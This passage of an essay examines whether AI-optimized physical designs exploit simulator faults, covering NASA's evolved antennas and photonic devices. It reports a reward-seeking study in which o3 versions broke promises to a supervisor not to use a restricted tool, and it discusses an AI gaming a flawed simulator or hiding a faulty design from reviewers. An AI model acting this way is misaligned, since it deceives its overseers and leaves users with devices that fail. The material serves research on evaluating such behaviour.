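The control matters because some of the difference comes from comparing two simulators. A 2° disagreement is a substantial part of the bat's 5° difference. The bat also matches its reference less closely than the other objects do, with a moment of inertia about its long axis (how hard it is to spin about that axis) 13% higher than the reference's.

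The attack worked without predicting everything that would happen later. For the basketball, the optimizer modeled only the first bounce off the backboard, and the later bounces off the rim amplified the difference. It shaped the cubes in a simple scene without friction, and they still toppled the stack in a scene with friction. The attack relied only on the assumption that objects are rigid, not on Bullet's code, so keeping the engineers' simulator secret would not have prevented it.

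A rigid-body simulator does not model deformation. That is missing physics rather than a numerical artifact, so halving the time step would not reveal it, and a second rigid-body engine would very likely give the same result. Engineers would have to simulate the deformation or build the object.

The experiment shows that such objects are possible in simulation, but not that they are likely. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that nobody knows how often they occur by accident or how hard they would be to make. The optimizer could choose any value within the permitted ranges, so some of the materials may not exist. The uniform objects behaved much more like their rigid versions, which suggests that ordinary solid parts are less at risk, though the experiment covered only five scenes. A ball made of thousands of different materials would also look strange to anyone who read the full design. An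 attacker would have to hide this from reviewers or rely on engineers who checked only the shape and mass.

### Whose standard a trained model follows

An AI could submit a bad device because it cares only about passing the check, even if it doesn't want the device to fail. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models follow the standard used to score their output when users or developers want something else.

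Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that required a restricted tool, but they first had to promise a supervisor not to use it. If the model's behaviour follows the grader, the two copies should act differently.

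The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

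In a separate test of coding style, another model's shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests. A third model, also trained to cheat, changed much less.

If the grader is a simulator with a known fault, a model like the late version of o3 might choose a design that passes the simulation instead of one that works. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments involved promises and coding style, not physical devices. The results on promises also come from an older model before it had any safety training, so they don't show how often the models engineers use now would do this. But they make it less safe to assume that a model asked for a working device will use the simulator only to check its work.

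An AI whose only goal is to pass the simulated test is less dangerous than one whose goal is to make the device fail. The first would submit a working design if that were the easier way to pass, so a more accurate simulator makes its designs better. The second would look for whatever errors remained in the simulator.

### Antennas and optical devices that worked when built

Exploits can help researchers fix their simulators. Sims found bugs through his creatures, and Lupu and colleagues used their jittering robot to correct its simulated contacts. Many optimized designs have worked outside the simulator, including one that flew in space.

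NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) consisted of three small satellites, each about half a metre across. In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) evolved bent-wire antennas for them. Each antenna had to work over a wide range of directions, with a gain of at least 0 dBic between 40° and 80° from its axis. (A gain of 0 dBic means the signal in that direction is as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.) The antenna also had to reflect little power back into the radio. Engineers measure this by the voltage standing wave ratio, which is 1 when nothing is reflected. The mission required a ratio below 1.2 for sending and below 1.5 for receiving.

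Several details of the search made it less likely to reward exploits. In the version that produced the leading design, the score set a target gain of 0.5 dBic, to leave room for errors in the simulation, and gave no extra credit for exceeding it or for lowering the standing wave ratio below 1.1. A design with an unrealistically high simulated gain would therefore have scored no better than one that just met the target. The program tested each antenna several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst result. To save time, the search treated the satellite's surface as an infinite flat plane. Lohn and colleagues then checked the designs on a surface with the satellite's real shape and size.

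Lohn and colleagues built their best antenna and measured it in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. Its gain met the requirement. Its standing wave ratios were slightly too high, which they blamed on a mismatch in the test equipment, and they expected a proper connection to bring the ratios within the limits. They compared the measurements with the mission's requirements, not with the simulated values, so the size of the reality gap isn't clear.

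This antenna never flew, because the mission moved to a lower orbit with different requirements. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the team evolved and built a replacement within a month and confirmed in the chamber that it met the new requirements. The satellites launched on March 22, 2006, and operated throughout their mission. On a model of the satellite, two evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two conventionally designed ones.

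The same group's antenna for a communications satellite is even stronger evidence that a large search doesn't have to end in an exploit. The three-stage search allowed for about 25 million simulated tests, hundreds of times as many as one of Sims's runs. The score again included a safety margin, because "simulation is never completely accurate". Only one of the 23 finalists exceeded the specification. The team checked and slightly adjusted it in a second, more accurate simulator, then built it. Linden and colleagues describe the measurements as largely consistent with the simulation.

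The physics probably helped, because the equations for radio waves around a metal wire are well established and nothing collides. The simulator, NEC4, solves for the currents at one frequency at a time, so false energy can't build up from one time step to the next.

A newer example comes from optics, where optimizers shape tiny structures that guide light. *Inverse-Designed Grating Couplers with Tunable Wavelength via Scaling and Biasing* (2025) describes patterned surfaces that move light into or out of a chip. The best simulated design had an efficiency of 52%, and the best one built reached 46%. The built design differed from the simulated one because the makers had to shrink the pattern to 94% of its size and shift its edges by 16 nanometres to compensate for variations in manufacturing. The 46% is also the best result from many devices, so it probably overstates the method's typical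 efficiency a little. *Inverse design of polarization-analyzing gratings* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a grating that sorts light by polarization. The grating still worked when built, although its measured efficiency and selectivity differed from the simulated ones.

### What these successes say about simulation alone

These examples still count as evidence even though people also tested a physical device in each one. The ST5 antenna would have worked even if NASA had skipped the chamber tests, so its simulated pass was correct. But NASA didn't know that until it ran the tests.

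The designers also learned things from building the devices that they hadn't learned from the simulations. Linden and colleagues found branching antennas hard to make precisely enough, so they ruled out branches for the replacement. The makers of the grating couplers learned that they had to change the size of the pattern. *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design* (2026) describes a general tendency for optimized optical devices to perform worse than their simulations predict.

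The successes are also few. Three evolved NASA antennas worked, although the first had a reflection problem. Even three successes in three attempts would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Researchers are also more likely to publish an antenna that worked than one that didn't. Engineers have more reason to trust a simulator if they have already used it to build many devices of the same kind. Simulation alone may be enough for a wire antenna that resembles earlier ones, if a failure would do little harm. The antennas provide little evidence about how well a new kind of gripper tested in a contact engine would work.

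Designs that work can also do badly in simulation. *In-Situ Inverse Design of a Plasma Metamaterial Beam Steering Device* (2026) twice optimized a device that steers microwaves, once in simulation and once by adjusting the real hardware. The settings found on the hardware separated the wanted signal from the unwanted one better in real measurements but did comparatively badly in simulation, so an engineer who relied on the simulator would have chosen the worse settings.

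### Predictions that could fail

If the argument from the cases is right, the reality gap should be largest for designs that depend on contact, fast motion or details about as small as the simulator's cells, and smallest for designs like wire antennas. *X2Real* (2026), a robot benchmark, gives some early support. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 for general tasks and fell to 0.74 when the comparison included tasks that need precise control. In one of those, placing glasses on a shelf, a policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. That policy had not trained in the simulator, so the gap wasn't an exploit. In a proper test, the same AI would optimize grippers and antennas with equal numbers of tries, and researchers would build the best designs of each. The prediction would be wrong if the antennas fell as far short of their simulated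 scores as the grippers did.

Within one kind of device, the gap between simulated and real performance should be largest where a small change matters most. *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* (2025) tested optical devices with changes in regions that the simulation rated as more or less sensitive. The real devices followed the predicted order, but at one of the two wavelengths, the losses in the most sensitive regions were larger than simulated. If other kinds of device show no such pattern, a simulator's sensitivity analysis would be a poor guide to what engineers should test first.

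More search should also widen the gap between simulated and real performance when a simulator has large, rare errors. Researchers could test this by building the best designs found after 100, 10,000 and a million tries. In a contact engine, the later designs should fall further short of their simulated scores, while antennas should show little change. If the gap stays the same in the contact engine, either such errors are rarer than the cases suggest or the search can't reach them. A score that stops rising once a design meets the specification with some margin, as NASA's did, should reduce the gap at every search size.

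Designs from an AI that never used the simulator should perform better when built than designs with the same simulated score that were found by searching in the simulator. If they don't, approximations the AI shares with the simulator, or its knowledge of published simulator code, may matter more than whether it had access to the simulator.

Højmark and colleagues' method could test the last prediction, which concerns the model's aims. Researchers would train two copies of a model to believe that different simulators, each with its own known fault, will judge their designs. Both copies would also be trained to believe that users want a device that works. If training has taught the model to follow its grader, each copy should favour designs that exploit the simulator it expects, and this difference between the copies should be larger late in training than early. If both copies submit equally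 sound designs, the results on promises and coding style don't apply to physical design.
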